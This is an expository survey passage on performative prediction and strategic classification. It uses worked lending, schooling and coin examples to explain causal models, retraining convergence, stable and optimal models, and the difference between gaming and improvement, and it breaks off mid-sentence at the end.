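# Causal mechanisms in performative prediction and strategic learning

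## What changes when a prediction is acted on

Performative prediction is prediction that changes the data or outcomes it concerns once someone acts on it. Researchers in machine learning gave the subject its present form in 2020. Their cases mostly involve an institution that scores people and acts on the scores, as when a bank sets interest rates, a hospital plans follow-up care, or a school district offers extra support. Below, the *decision-maker* is the institution that trains a model and acts on its scores, and an *agent* is a person the model scores. X stands for the agent's features (income, past grades), Y for the outcome the decision-maker wants to predict, and Ŷ for the score.

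Suppose a lender charges flagged applicants a higher interest rate. In this invented example, one type of borrower has a 10% chance of defaulting at the low rate and a 20% chance at the high rate, because larger payments are harder to keep up. The lender's model gives these borrowers a default risk of 20%, so the lender flags them and charges the high rate. About 200 out of a thousand then default, so an auditor who compares the scores with the repayment records finds nothing wrong.

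If a second model had scored the same thousand people at 10%, the lender would have given them the low rate. About 100 would have defaulted, so that model would have passed the same audit. Each model is accurate if the lender uses it, but using the first leads to about a hundred more defaults. The auditor can't find these extra defaults in the repayment records, because the records don't show what would have happened at the other rate.

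### The fixed distribution

Supervised learning, the standard way of training such models, starts from recorded pairs of features and outcomes. It assumes that these pairs and the ones the model is later used on all come from one fixed probability distribution. Training searches for the parameters with the lowest expected error, or *loss*, on that distribution. In *Causality for Machine Learning*, Schölkopf (2019) counts this assumption among the conditions behind machine learning's successes and adds that engineers often arrange their data to satisfy it.

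Acting on a prediction breaks the assumption that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. Schölkopf's example is a web shop that recommends a laptop to a customer who is looking for a laptop rucksack. The two purchases go together in the sales data, and each is equally informative about the other. But people want the rucksack because they already own the laptop, so recommending a laptop is silly. The recommendation is meant to change what the customer does, while the sales data come from customers whom nobody was trying to influence in that way.

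Perdomo and colleagues (2020), whose paper gave the field its name, put this dependence into the mathematics. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain, the single distribution gives way to a *distribution map* D(θ): for each setting θ of the model's parameters, the distribution of features and outcomes that results from deploying that model. If D(θ) is the same for every θ, the old assumption holds. If it varies, a model's error depends on θ twice over, through its predictions and through the data that its use brings about. (The next section builds the notions of performative risk and stability on this.)

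The distribution map does not specify why the data change. According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), performative prediction differs from neighbouring theories mainly in assuming that the data respond smoothly to the model, while the other frameworks start from what agents want. That assumption is general, but Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) write in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that they know of no one who has collected a distribution map from real deployments. Most experiments add an assumed response to an ordinary dataset, so their results depend on the mechanism the researcher chose. Real data can also leave the mechanism unclear. If a lender's defaults rise after it deploys a model, the new data alone do not show whether higher interest rates caused the defaults or risky applicants learned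 to look safe.

### Observing a value and setting it

The usual language for such questions is the *structural causal model*, a set of equations saying how each variable arises from its direct causes and from noise, the noise standing for everything that the model leaves out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill, with no noise:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
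- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

An arrow runs from each cause to its effect, as in Gas level → Flame → Meat cooked. The equations work in one direction only, so putting cooked meat on the grill does not light the flame.

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside. It replaces the equation for that variable with a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Suppose the knob is on high, so the flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done. The intervention do(Flame = 1) makes the meat rare but leaves the gas level at 3, because changes pass only in the direction of the arrows. A randomised drug trial is an intervention because a coin flip determines who takes the drug, instead of education, insurance and the other factors that normally influence it.

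A *counterfactual* is a question about a particular case whose outcome has already occurred, such as whether a steak that came out well done would have been rare if the flame had been low. The calculation is the same, except that everything else about the case stays in place, including its noise.

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) gives an example in which the direction of causation matters a great deal. A software company screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects (X), which it treats as a sign of engineering skill (Y). Skilled people may contribute more (Y → X), or contributing may make people skilled (X → Y). An example with invented numbers shows how little the company can learn from its files. Suppose X and Y are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and U is independent noise with the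 same distribution.

- If skill causes contributions, let X = 0.6Y + 0.8U.
- If contributions cause skill, let Y = 0.6X + 0.8U.

Both worlds produce the same joint distribution, with a correlation of 0.6. In both, applicants with X = 2 have an average skill of 1.2, so P(Y | X = 2), the distribution of skill among people *observed* to have that value, is identical. If everyone is made to contribute at level 2, average skill rises to 1.2 in the second world, but in the first the intervention deletes the equation for X and average skill stays at 0. So P(Y | do(X = 2)) differs between the two worlds, even though the company could not tell them apart from its existing files, however many it had. The screening model is equally accurate in both until applicants start responding to it.

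The counterfactual version concerns one person, an applicant with X = 0 and Y = 1. In the second world, her noise term must be 1, so if X had been 2, her skill would have been 1.2 + 1 = 2.2. In the first world, it would still have been 1. Miller and colleagues need counterfactuals because an agent decides how to respond based on the features she already has, so the question is what would happen to that particular agent.

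There is a further possibility, *confounding*, in which something unrecorded causes both variables. Schölkopf's illustration is the reported correlation between storks and human births across European countries. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might drive both. Without further assumptions, observations of two variables cannot decide between these stories. (With three or more variables the position improves somewhat, since some causal graphs then imply patterns of independence that others do not.)

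*Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (2024) points out that selection can also produce a correlation between two variables when neither causes the other and they have no common cause. This matters to lenders, who see repayment only for the loans they approved. If a bank accepts anyone with either a high income or a long clean record, the two will tend to be negatively correlated among its customers, even if they are unrelated in the population.

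### Two routes from a model to its data

Deployment changes data along two main routes, and it is easy to run them together because a single bank can set off both. In the *feature route*, agents change what the model measures:

decision rule f → agent's features X → score Ŷ

In the *decision route*, the score triggers an action that changes what happens to the agent:

features X → score Ŷ → decision → outcome Y

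The feature route is the older subject in machine learning, where it is called *strategic classification*. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that pupils with many books at home do well at school. If a school admitted pupils on that basis, parents would soon buy books and leave them unread. The paper models this as a game with two moves. First, the decision-maker publishes a decision rule f. Then an agent with features x chooses new features x′ to maximize f(x′) − c(x, x′), where c is the cost of the change. That choice is the agent's *best response*. Since f is +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, a rejected agent gains 2 by being accepted, and so changes its features only if it can gain acceptance at a cost below 2.

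Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each book costs 0.05 on this scale, so a family will buy fewer than 40. The school wants the pupils whose homes originally held more than 100 books. If it announces a threshold of 100, every family with more than 60 can reach it by buying books. If it announces 140, only the families it wanted will reach it. The school's accuracy recovers, though qualified families may now have to buy up to 40 books they will not read.

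Hardt and colleagues show that a decision-maker can efficiently learn near-optimal rules of this kind when the cost of a move is roughly a value assigned to the new position minus a value assigned to the old one. For general cost functions, finding even an approximately optimal rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a central conjecture of computer science (P ≠ NP) is false. They also tested their method on review spam from a Brazilian social network, simulating how the spammers would respond, and it beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming.

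Kehrenberg and colleagues include the best response in the linear case among their standard examples. Let the score be w·x, with weights w, and let the cost of moving from x to x′ be (k/2)‖x′ − x‖², which rises steeply for large changes. The marginal gain from moving is w and the marginal cost is k(x′ − x), so the agent's best response is x′ = x + w/k. Every agent shifts by the same amount and moves furthest along the features with the largest weights. This assumes agents know w, which few loan applicants do.

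The chain for the feature route has no arrow from X to Y. Hardt and colleagues judge the decision-maker's accuracy against the agent's *original* features, so in their model changing a feature never changes the outcome. That seems right for unread books but wrong for an example in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020), where an insurer gives a discount to people who have taken a driving course. If the lessons make people drive better, customers who take the course for the discount will have fewer accidents, and the insurer's prices will stay accurate. But it may be that careful people take courses and the lessons add nothing. A later section formally defines gaming (a higher score and no better outcome) and improvement.

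On the decision route, agents need not do anything or even know that a model exists. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) gave this case its name. In one of its examples, a school district predicts which pupils will fail to graduate and gives extra help to those at high risk. The help changes a pupil's chance of graduating but not their past grades. Formally, the probability of the outcome is a function p*(x, ŷ) of the agent's features x and the agent's own score ŷ. For the borrowers at the start of this section, p* is 0.1 with a low score and 0.2 with a high one. The formula is an idealisation because it excludes any effect of other people's scores. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a school has finite resources, so help for one pupil can mean less for another.

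The distinction between observing and setting also applies to the score. Suppose half of the lender's applicants have short credit histories and default at 10% on the low rate and 20% on the high one. The other half have long histories and default at 4% and 8%. The model flags exactly the applicants with short histories. In the records, flagged borrowers default at 20% and the rest at 4%, a gap of 16 points. That gap mixes the effect of the interest rate with the difference between the two groups. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose separating them by assigning predictions at random during data collection, before anyone trains a model. If a coin flip decides the rate, the high-rate group defaults at 14% and the low-rate group at 7%. The 7-point difference is the average effect of do(Ŷ).

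By their formula, this lender would need roughly 150 borrowers at each rate to detect the effect. If the two default rates were 10% and 11%, it would need over 7,000. These figures are on the low side, because at these sample sizes the expected difference only just reaches statistical significance, and the test would miss the effect about half the time. The simple version of the test also compares only averages, so it would not detect the effect of a decision that harmed some people and helped others by the same amount.

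Bank lending shows both routes. A high risk score leads to a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely, and customers change their payment patterns to look safer. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider the second effect harder to fix, because the lender could in principle handle the first by predicting default separately for each interest rate. But this requires records of similar borrowers at different rates, which the lender won't have if one model has always set the rates.

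### Self-fulfilling and self-negating predictions

Acting on a prediction can make the predicted outcome more likely (a *self-fulfilling* prediction) or less likely (a *self-negating* one). *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) illustrates each with a hospital model. When the first model predicts a high risk of death, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment and move to supportive care, and the patient then dies. When the second predicts a high risk of readmission soon after discharge, the patient receives follow-up care, which keeps them out of hospital.

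Both models act through the same causal chain, but their measured accuracy will look very different. The mortality model appears more accurate the more doctors rely on it, while the readmission model seems to have raised more false alarms the better the follow-up care works. A hospital that judged them by accuracy alone would therefore keep the model that may be causing deaths and drop the one that helps. Self-negation can also occur through the feature route, where a large weight on books in the home destroys the correlation that justified the weight. The dispute over whether social events can be forecast accurately at all goes back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1928. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proved that accurate forecasts are always achievable and often undesirable, a result discussed in a later section.

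### The questions of 2020

Four papers from 2020 began connecting these effects to causes. Perdomo and colleagues asked when a decision-maker who keeps retraining on the data its own models produce will settle on one model, and how good that model will be. Miller and colleagues asked how much a decision-maker must know about causes to design a rule that leads agents to improve. Shavit and colleagues asked how to find the best linear rule for each of three aims (accurate predictions after agents respond, better outcomes, and correct estimates of how much each feature affects the outcome). In *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues asked whether plain retraining on agents' responses can reveal which features matter. The last three papers deal with the feature route. The framework of Perdomo and colleagues covers both routes,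 since a distribution map can describe a change in features, outcomes or both.

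## Performative prediction: retraining, stable models and best models

A lender whose model has gone out of date will usually refit it on recent records. If the model itself changed those records, the new version will change them again. Perdomo and colleagues showed that whether repeated retraining converges depends on the shape of the loss and on how strongly the data respond to the model.

Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss of the model with parameters θ on a case z = (x, y), meaning one agent's features and outcome. The *performative risk* is a model's expected loss on the data its own deployment produces:

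PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data it produces:

θ_PS = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_PS)

A decision-maker can check whether its current model is stable by collecting data under that model and testing whether any other model fits them better. Checking whether the model is optimal requires knowing how each alternative would perform on the data its own deployment would have produced, and the decision-maker has no record of those data.

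Retraining fits each new model to the data that the last one produced:

θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_t)

A stable model is a fixed point of this update, so refitting returns the same model. An optimal model is the one a decision-maker would choose if it could anticipate the response, as the school did when it raised its threshold to 140 books.

### The biased coin

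Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. A feature X is either +1 or −1. The model predicts that Y = 1 with probability ½ + θX, while the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX. The loss is squared error. μ is the part of the outcome that X predicts regardless of the model, and ε is the strength of the feedback. When ε is positive, predictions are partly self-fulfilling.

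If μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, then before anyone uses a model, Y = 1 in 70% of the cases with X = 1, so the ordinary fit is θ = 0.2. Once the decision-maker deploys that model, the rate rises to 74%, and the next fit is 0.24. The next two fits are 0.248 and 0.2496. Each step covers four fifths of the remaining distance to the stable value, μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, where the model's prediction of 75% for X = 1 matches the rate that occurs when it is deployed.

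The performative risk in this example works out as 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ², which is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.333. Squared error is the sum of two parts, the randomness of the outcome and the squared gap between the predicted and the true probability:

| Model | Predicted at X = 1 | Occurs at X = 1 | Randomness | Squared gap | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit, θ = 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.1924 | 0.0016 | 0.1940 |
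| Stable, θ = 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal, θ = 0.333 | 83% | 77% | 0.1789 | 0.0044 | 0.1833 |

The model with the lowest error is miscalibrated. It overstates the probability at X = 1, which pushes outcomes towards its predictions and makes them less random. This reduces the error by more than the miscalibration adds. A decision-maker who retrained would replace this model, because the best fit to the data it produces is 0.267. With self-negating feedback, the optimal model understates the probability instead. If ε is −0.2, the stable model predicts 67% and the optimal one predicts 64%, because a higher prediction would move the probability of the outcome closer to 50%.

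Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning*, which lowers the loss on the current data, from *steering*, which changes the data. Suppose the stable model is in use. On the data collected while it is in use, the optimal model would have a loss of 0.1944, worse than the stable model's 0.1875. But deploying the optimal model would change outcomes and lower its loss by 0.0111, to 0.1833. The decision-maker can't detect this improvement from the existing records, so Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers.

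### Why retraining can settle

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues uses three quantities:

- *Sensitivity*, ε, limits how strongly the data respond to the model. If two models are a distance d apart, their distributions are at most εd apart. The distance between distributions is the *earth mover's distance*, the smallest average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other.
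- *Smoothness*, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss (its gradient with respect to θ) changes when either the model or the data change.
- *Strong convexity*, γ, is a minimum amount of upward curvature. The loss must curve at least as much as a parabola whose slope increases by γ per unit of distance.

If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. When two deployed models are a distance d apart, their data differ by at most εd, so at any given θ the slopes of the two expected losses differ by at most βεd. Each slope rises by at least γ per unit of distance, so the two minimum points are at most βεd/γ apart. Refitting therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. This factor is below 1 when ε < γ/β, so refitting is a *contraction*, meaning that it always brings models closer together, and repeating it shrinks all distances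 towards zero.

In the coin example β/γ is 1, so the factor is ε = 0.2, which matches the sequence above. At this rate, two refits cut the distance to the stable model by at least 90%, whereas a factor of 0.9 would require 22 refits.

The theorem assumes that the decision-maker sees the whole distribution each time. With finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues show that the models still reach a small neighbourhood of the stable one, but their guarantee requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of features. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review later work showing that updates that take much less computation also converge. A decision-maker can adjust the model slightly after each new case and deploy it immediately, or make many adjustments between deployments. The second approach needs fewer deployments but more data, and works better when the feedback is strong.

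### What goes wrong without each condition

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing.

Retraining can fail to converge when the feedback is too strong. Suppose the loss is (y − θ)² and the outcome is y = 1 + εθ, so that each refit replaces θ with 1 + εθ. With ε = 0.5, retraining from 0 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, converging to 2. With ε = 1, it gives 1, 2, 3 and so on without converging, because no stable model exists. With ε = 2, a stable model exists at −1, but retraining from 0 gives 1, 3, 7 and keeps moving further from it.

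*The loss is convex but not strongly convex.* Let the loss be yθ, a straight line in θ, with θ between −1 and 1 and the outcome y equal to εθ. The stable model is θ = 0. From any other start, retraining jumps back and forth between −1 and 1, however weak the feedback, because a sloping line has its lowest point at one end.

If the loss has a kink, and so is not smooth, a small change in the data can move its lowest point a long way. In the paper's example with ε = 0.1, retraining alternates between 2 and −5.

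Retraining may never settle if a small change in the model makes the data jump. Suppose the outcome is 1 whenever θ is at most ½, and 0 whenever θ is higher. For example, θ could be the predicted chance that a group of pupils will drop out, with the school offering help that always works if the prediction exceeds ½. Retraining then gives 1, 0, 1, 0 forever, and no stable model exists. Every model in the sequence is as wrong as possible. The school predicts that all the pupils will drop out, helps them, and sees them all graduate. It then predicts that none will drop out, offers no help, and sees them all drop out. A constant prediction of ½ would have a loss of 0.25 instead of 1. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) points out that decision-makers in practice often act only when a score crosses a threshold, so a tiny change in the model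 can abruptly change what happens to a person.

### How far a stable model can be from the best one

Perdomo and colleagues prove that any stable model is within a distance of 2L_zε/γ of any optimal model, where L_z limits how fast the loss changes when the data change. The first version of the paper, from February 2020, instead assumed a limit on how fast the loss changes with θ, and the 2021 revision corrected this.

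The proof shows why the bound needs a limit on how fast the loss changes with the data. Let d be the distance between the two models. The stable model has the lowest loss on the data it produces, so by strong convexity the optimal model's loss on that data is higher by at least γd²/2. Deploying the optimal model changes the data by at most εd, which lowers its loss by at most L_zεd. Once deployed, the optimal model does at least as well as the stable model, so this reduction must be at least as large as the initial gap. Therefore γd²/2 ≤ L_zεd, which gives d ≤ 2L_zε/γ.

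The bound can be loose. For the coin, with θ between 0 and 1, it allows a distance of 0.4, while the actual distance is 0.083. It is also uninformative when feedback is strong or the loss is nearly flat. Weak feedback doesn't guarantee that the best model is easy to find. The coin with μ = −0.1 and ε = 0.6 still satisfies the condition for convergence, but its performative risk rises from 0.25 at θ = 0 to 0.30 at θ = 0.5, then falls back to 0.25 at θ = 1. A decision-maker who tried small changes and kept the ones that helped would end up at θ = 0 or θ = 1, depending on where it started.

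### The credit-scoring simulation

To test retraining, Perdomo and colleagues built a simulated lender from a public credit dataset with records of 18,357 people, 45% of whom had defaulted. The lender predicts default from ten features using logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights that makes the loss strongly convex. Applicants can change three features: how much of their available credit they use, how many credit lines they have open, and how many property loans they have. Each applicant follows the linear best response described earlier, moving from x to x − εθ on those three features, where ε is the inverse of the cost of change. The sign is negative because applicants want a low default score.

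Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when ε was large. The theorem was conservative, guaranteeing convergence only for the smallest of the four values tested (0.01, 1, 100 and 1,000). In a smaller version with two features, retraining still settled close to the optimum at ε = 25 but oscillated at ε = 100.

The gaming in this simulation is mild. All applicants shift their features by the same amount, so the deployed model's scores fall equally and the ranking of applicants doesn't change. Real applicants differ in what they know and what they are able to change. More importantly, changing a feature in the simulation never changes the outcome, as with the unread books. The simulation therefore shows that retraining can cope with one kind of gaming, but it can't show whether retraining would encourage people to become better borrowers, because the simulated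 applicants have no way to do so.

### One theory for every causal graph

In causal terms, D(θ) is the distribution of features and outcomes under do(θ), an intervention that sets the model's parameters. The first version of the paper states that the results hold for any structural causal model, so there is no need to specify the graph. The same theorem therefore covers interest rates that cause defaults, applicants who game a score, and drivers who follow a traffic forecast.

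But two worlds can have the same distribution map and differ completely in what the model does to people. Suppose that in the coin example Y = 1 means repaying a loan, and X = 1 means having savings in the top half of all applicants. Among 1,000 applicants, 350 of the 500 in the top half would repay if there were no model, and 150 of the 500 in the bottom half. With the stable model in use, these numbers become 375 and 125. There are at least two ways this could happen:

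- The lender offers better terms to people with high scores and worse terms to the rest. As a result, 25 people in the top half repay who would otherwise have defaulted, and 25 in the bottom half default who would otherwise have repaid.
- Applicants respond to the score by moving their savings around. Of those who were going to repay, 25 move into the top half and displace 25 who were going to default. Nobody's repayment changes.

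If these numbers grow in proportion to θ, both worlds have the same D(θ) for every θ, and hence the same stable model, optimal model and performative risk. But replacing the stable model with the optimal one would cause about eight more people in the bottom half to default in the first world, and none in the second. The lender can't tell from the distribution map which world it is in. It also can't use the map to predict what would happen if it capped its interest rates or stopped asking about savings, because those are interventions on other parts of the graph.

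The theory is general because it leaves out the information needed to judge who is better or worse off. Low performative risk means only that predictions are close to outcomes, and a hospital could have a stable model that keeps harming patients.

### Searching for the optimal model

Retraining uses only part of the slope of the performative risk. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, Izzo and colleagues wrote the full slope in 2021 as the sum of two terms, one for the change in the loss on the current data and one for the change in the data. In the coin example, the first term is zero at the stable model, which is why retraining stops there. The second is −0.1, so a small increase in θ would lower the performative risk. At the optimum, the two terms are 0.133 and −0.133, so they cancel out.

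The second term is hard to estimate because it depends on how the data would respond. One way to estimate it is to deploy slightly different models and compare their risks. This finds the best model only if the performative risk has a single local minimum. In 2021, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic identified conditions that guarantee this. The conditions hold, for example, when the features shift in proportion to θ and the loss has enough curvature. For such cases, they proposed fitting a model of the shift and then calculating the optimum. In their experiments, this method reached the optimum much faster than repeated small updates to the model, provided that the assumed form of the shift was correct.

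Jagadeesan and colleagues, in 2022, needed much weaker assumptions. After deploying one model, a decision-maker can use the resulting data to calculate any other model's loss. If it also knows limits on L_z and ε, it knows how much that loss could change once the other model was deployed and produced its own data. Suppose the coin's stable model is in use and someone proposes θ = 0.9. On the current data, this model would have a loss of 0.61. Deploying it could lower the loss by at most 2 × 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.26, to 0.35, which is still far above the stable model's 0.1875. The decision-maker can therefore reject it without deploying it. However, this requires knowing a limit on ε, which describes how people respond.

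The problem is simpler in Kim and Perdomo's setting, where a person's score affects only that person's outcome. They showed that it is enough to learn the function p*(x, ŷ) and then choose the score with the lowest expected loss for each person. Learning p* requires records of similar people who received different scores. As with the lender's interest rates, a single model does not provide such records.

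### Populations that respond slowly

In the basic framework, the same model always produces the same distribution, regardless of what came before it. In reality, people take time to respond. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that traffic may adjust to a navigation app within hours, while loan applicants may take years to work out how a new scoring model treats them. If a lender has to wait that long for each new set of data, even a few rounds of retraining could take decades. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution to this problem.

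Brown and colleagues added memory to the framework in 2022. In their version, the data distribution depends on both the current model and the previous distribution, so a stable outcome consists of a model that fits the distribution best and a distribution that stays the same while that model is in use. They proved that retraining still converges to such an outcome if the dependence on both is weak enough. Ray and colleagues studied a simple version in which, in each period, a fraction of the population behaves as before and the rest respond to the latest model.

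Suppose half the coin's population responds in each period. Retraining then gives 0.2, 0.22, 0.232, 0.239 and so on, converging to the same 0.25 as before, but more slowly. The delay causes more trouble for someone looking for the optimal model. If the decision-maker replaces the stable model with the optimal one, the loss rises from 0.1875 to 0.1889 in the first period, then falls to 0.1861 in the second and eventually to 0.1833. A decision-maker who ran a one-period trial would have rejected the better model, because most of the added loss from miscalibration appears immediately, while steering reduces the loss gradually.

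Izzo and colleagues showed in 2022 how to estimate the long-run slope without waiting for the population to settle. Their method measures how the next distribution depends on the model and the previous distribution, then calculates the distribution that repeated responses would lead to. It needs many observed transitions, and each one requires a deployment.

### Strong feedback: results from 2026

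For several years, nearly all stability guarantees required weak, smooth feedback. Three papers from 2026 study feedback that is strong or not smooth, and they reach quite different conclusions because they set different requirements.

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, show that finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete once εβ/γ is slightly above 1. Problems in this class always have a solution, but researchers believe that no efficient method, retraining or otherwise, can find one in general. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium of a game. The proof uses a loss whose best fit is the average of the data. If deploying θ produces data with average g(θ), each refit turns θ into g(θ), and a stable model is a solution of θ = g(θ). Since g can be almost any function, any hard problem of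 this form can be written as a population's response. The result holds even for a quadratic loss and a linear response, if the parameters have to stay within bounds. However, it concerns worst cases with many parameters, and a one-parameter problem like the coin stays easy.

Farina and Perdomo avoid this obstacle by letting the decision-maker pick at random from a collection of models instead of using a single one. They call the collection stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on all the data that the collection produces. Such a collection always exists, and the decision-maker can find one by running any *no-regret* algorithm, meaning one whose average loss over time approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. These algorithms keep their guarantee even against an adversary who sees each model before choosing the next case. A population that responds to the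 model is no harder to handle than such an adversary, so the proof needs no assumption about how people respond, and it extends to populations with memory.

Retraining on all past data, rather than only the latest, is a no-regret algorithm when the loss is strongly convex. In the dropout example that alternated between 1 and 0, it gives 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7 and so on, approaching 1/2. The average loss falls towards 0.25, which in this case is also the optimum. In general, though, a stable collection can be as far from optimal as a stable model can. Using a collection also means that two identical applicants may receive different scores because the lender was using different models when they applied.

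*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) keeps a single model but assumes more about the response. The average outcome for a person or item with features x is s(x) + b·f(x), where f(x) is the prediction, b is the strength of the feedback and s(x) is a *stable signal* that doesn't depend on the model. In Hardt's example, a video platform predicts how long people will watch each video. The signal is the video's quality, and the feedback arises because the platform displays videos more prominently if it expects people to watch them.

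Let q be a video's quality relative to the average, and let b = 3. Ordinary retraining from zero gives predictions of q, 4q, 13q and so on, growing without limit. The stable model predicts −q/2, which ranks the videos in reverse order of quality. Its predictions come true because the platform shows the good videos less. Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions solves the problem. With a penalty of strength δ, each refit divides the new prediction by 1 + δ, and retraining converges whenever b is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. With δ = 6, the predictions settle at q/4. The videos are now in the right order, though the actual watch time relative to the average is 1.75q, seven times the prediction. That may be good enough for ranking videos, but a lender that needs probabilities of default couldn't use such scores as they stand.

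Hardt also shows that two refits are enough to measure the feedback. In the coin example, the first three models are 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248. The second step, 0.008, is a fifth of the first, 0.04, so ε = 0.2. Then μ = 0.24 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.2, and the decision-maker can calculate both the stable model and the optimal one from ε and μ without further trials.

This works only if nothing else changes in the meantime. Suppose μ rises from 0.2 to 0.21 before the last refit, perhaps because the economy has shifted. The third model is then 0.258 instead of 0.248, and the same calculation gives a feedback strength of 0.45 and an "optimal" θ of 1.5, when the true optimum is 0.35. A θ of 1.5 would mean predicting a probability of 200%.

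## Gaming and improvement as a question about causes

The same distribution map can describe a lender whose terms help people repay and one whose applicants only move their savings around. Miller and colleagues distinguish such cases by asking how each agent's response affects the outcome. Common sense is not a reliable guide to this effect. For example, they cite evidence from Gubler, Larkin and Pierce (2016) suggesting that rewarding employees for punctuality does not raise productivity, although one might expect it to.

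### A response as an intervention

An agent with features x sees the rule f and moves to her best response, written Δ(x; f). Miller and colleagues treat this move as an intervention on the features she changes, in a structural causal model of the features, the outcome and the score. The outcome and her other features then take the values that follow from her change.

The effect on her is a counterfactual, because her original features carry information about her noise terms. Take a chain in which practice (X) produces skill (Y), and skill produces a test score (Z):

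- X = U_X
- Y = X + U_Y
- Z = Y + U_Z

The noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. An applicant with X = 0 and Z = 2 did better on the test than her practice would suggest. On average, half of that surplus comes from skill and half from luck on the day, so her expected skill is 1. If she now practises until X = 1, her expected skill is 2. For an applicant picked at random, do(X = 1) gives an expected skill of 1.

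Miller and colleagues define the *improvement* that a rule produces as the average change it causes in the outcome:

I(f) = E[Y after each agent moves from x to Δ(x; f)] − E[Y]

The first average is over the starting features x and, for each x, over the noise terms that agents with those features may have. By their definition, the rule incentivises improvement if I(f) is positive and gaming otherwise.

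In both of the software company's possible worlds, the best prediction of skill from open-source contributions is 0.6x. Suppose the company publishes this as its score, and each applicant maximizes their score minus the effort of adding a contributions, which is a²/2. Everyone then adds 0.6, and every score rises by 0.36. If contributions cause skill, average skill also rises by 0.36, so I(f) = 0.36 and the scores stay accurate on average. If skill causes contributions, I(f) = 0 and the company overrates its applicants by 0.36 on average.

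Miller and colleagues compare I(f) to what medical statisticians call the effect of treatment on the treated, the average effect among the people who received a treatment. Here the treatment is exposure to the rule, and everyone receives it, so there is no untreated group for comparison. The company could therefore measure I(f) by comparing skill before and after deployment only if nothing else had changed in between.

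The definition is coarse. A rule that nobody responds to has I(f) = 0 and so counts as incentivising gaming, although Miller and colleagues describe gaming informally as a response that changes the prediction and not the outcome. I(f) is also an average, so it can be positive even when most people who respond are gaming the rule. For example, a school's rule could lead a few pupils to study much harder and a thousand families to buy books they don't read. Miller and colleagues therefore also define I(f; x), the improvement among agents who started with features x.

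Some earlier papers avoid causal language by assuming a "qualification function" that turns features into true quality. Miller and colleagues point out that this is the strongest causal model possible, since it makes the features the only causes of the outcome. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) uses a probabilistic version, which assumes that P(Y = 1 | X), the chance of a good outcome given the features, still holds when agents change those features. The paper presents this as a way to avoid sorting features into causal and non-causal beforehand, but the assumption in effect treats every feature as causal, which would be right in only one of the software company's two worlds.

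In Shrivastava and colleagues' model, responding to the rule can never make an agent less qualified. They argue that their assumptions suit features such as skills and substantive credentials better than mere signals, and they check the assumed shape of the relationship on real datasets. But one can't tell from records collected before deployment whether the relationship will hold once people respond to the rule.

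### Scoring only causal features

There is a good argument for scoring only causal features. In the running example from *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026), an applicant's income affects whether they repay a loan. Education only correlates with repayment, because socioeconomic status influences both.

Suppose applicants repay if their income in thousands plus a hidden factor between −10 and +10 is at least 50. Everyone with an income of at least 60 repays, and nobody below 40 does. A bank that looks only at income sets its threshold at 60. If applicants are willing to raise their income by 20 or more to get the loan, everyone between 40 and 60 will raise their income to 60 and repay. Anyone who still falls short has an income below 40 and would have defaulted, so the bank makes no mistakes. If the bank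 also gave points for education, some applicants might get a diploma instead of raising their income, and then default.

Góis and colleagues prove that a perfect rule of this kind exists whenever the hidden factor matters only within a limited range and agents are willing to change enough to leave that range. The rule remains perfect if agents become willing to change more. Without a limit on the hidden factor, there may be no income at which everyone repays.

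Knowing which features are causal still does not settle what a rule will do. Miller and colleagues show this with the same three equations as in the chain from practice to skill to test score. The rule scores only Z, the test. Changing Z has no effect on skill, so one would expect nothing but gaming. Agents can change both X and Z, and changes of a_X and a_Z together cost

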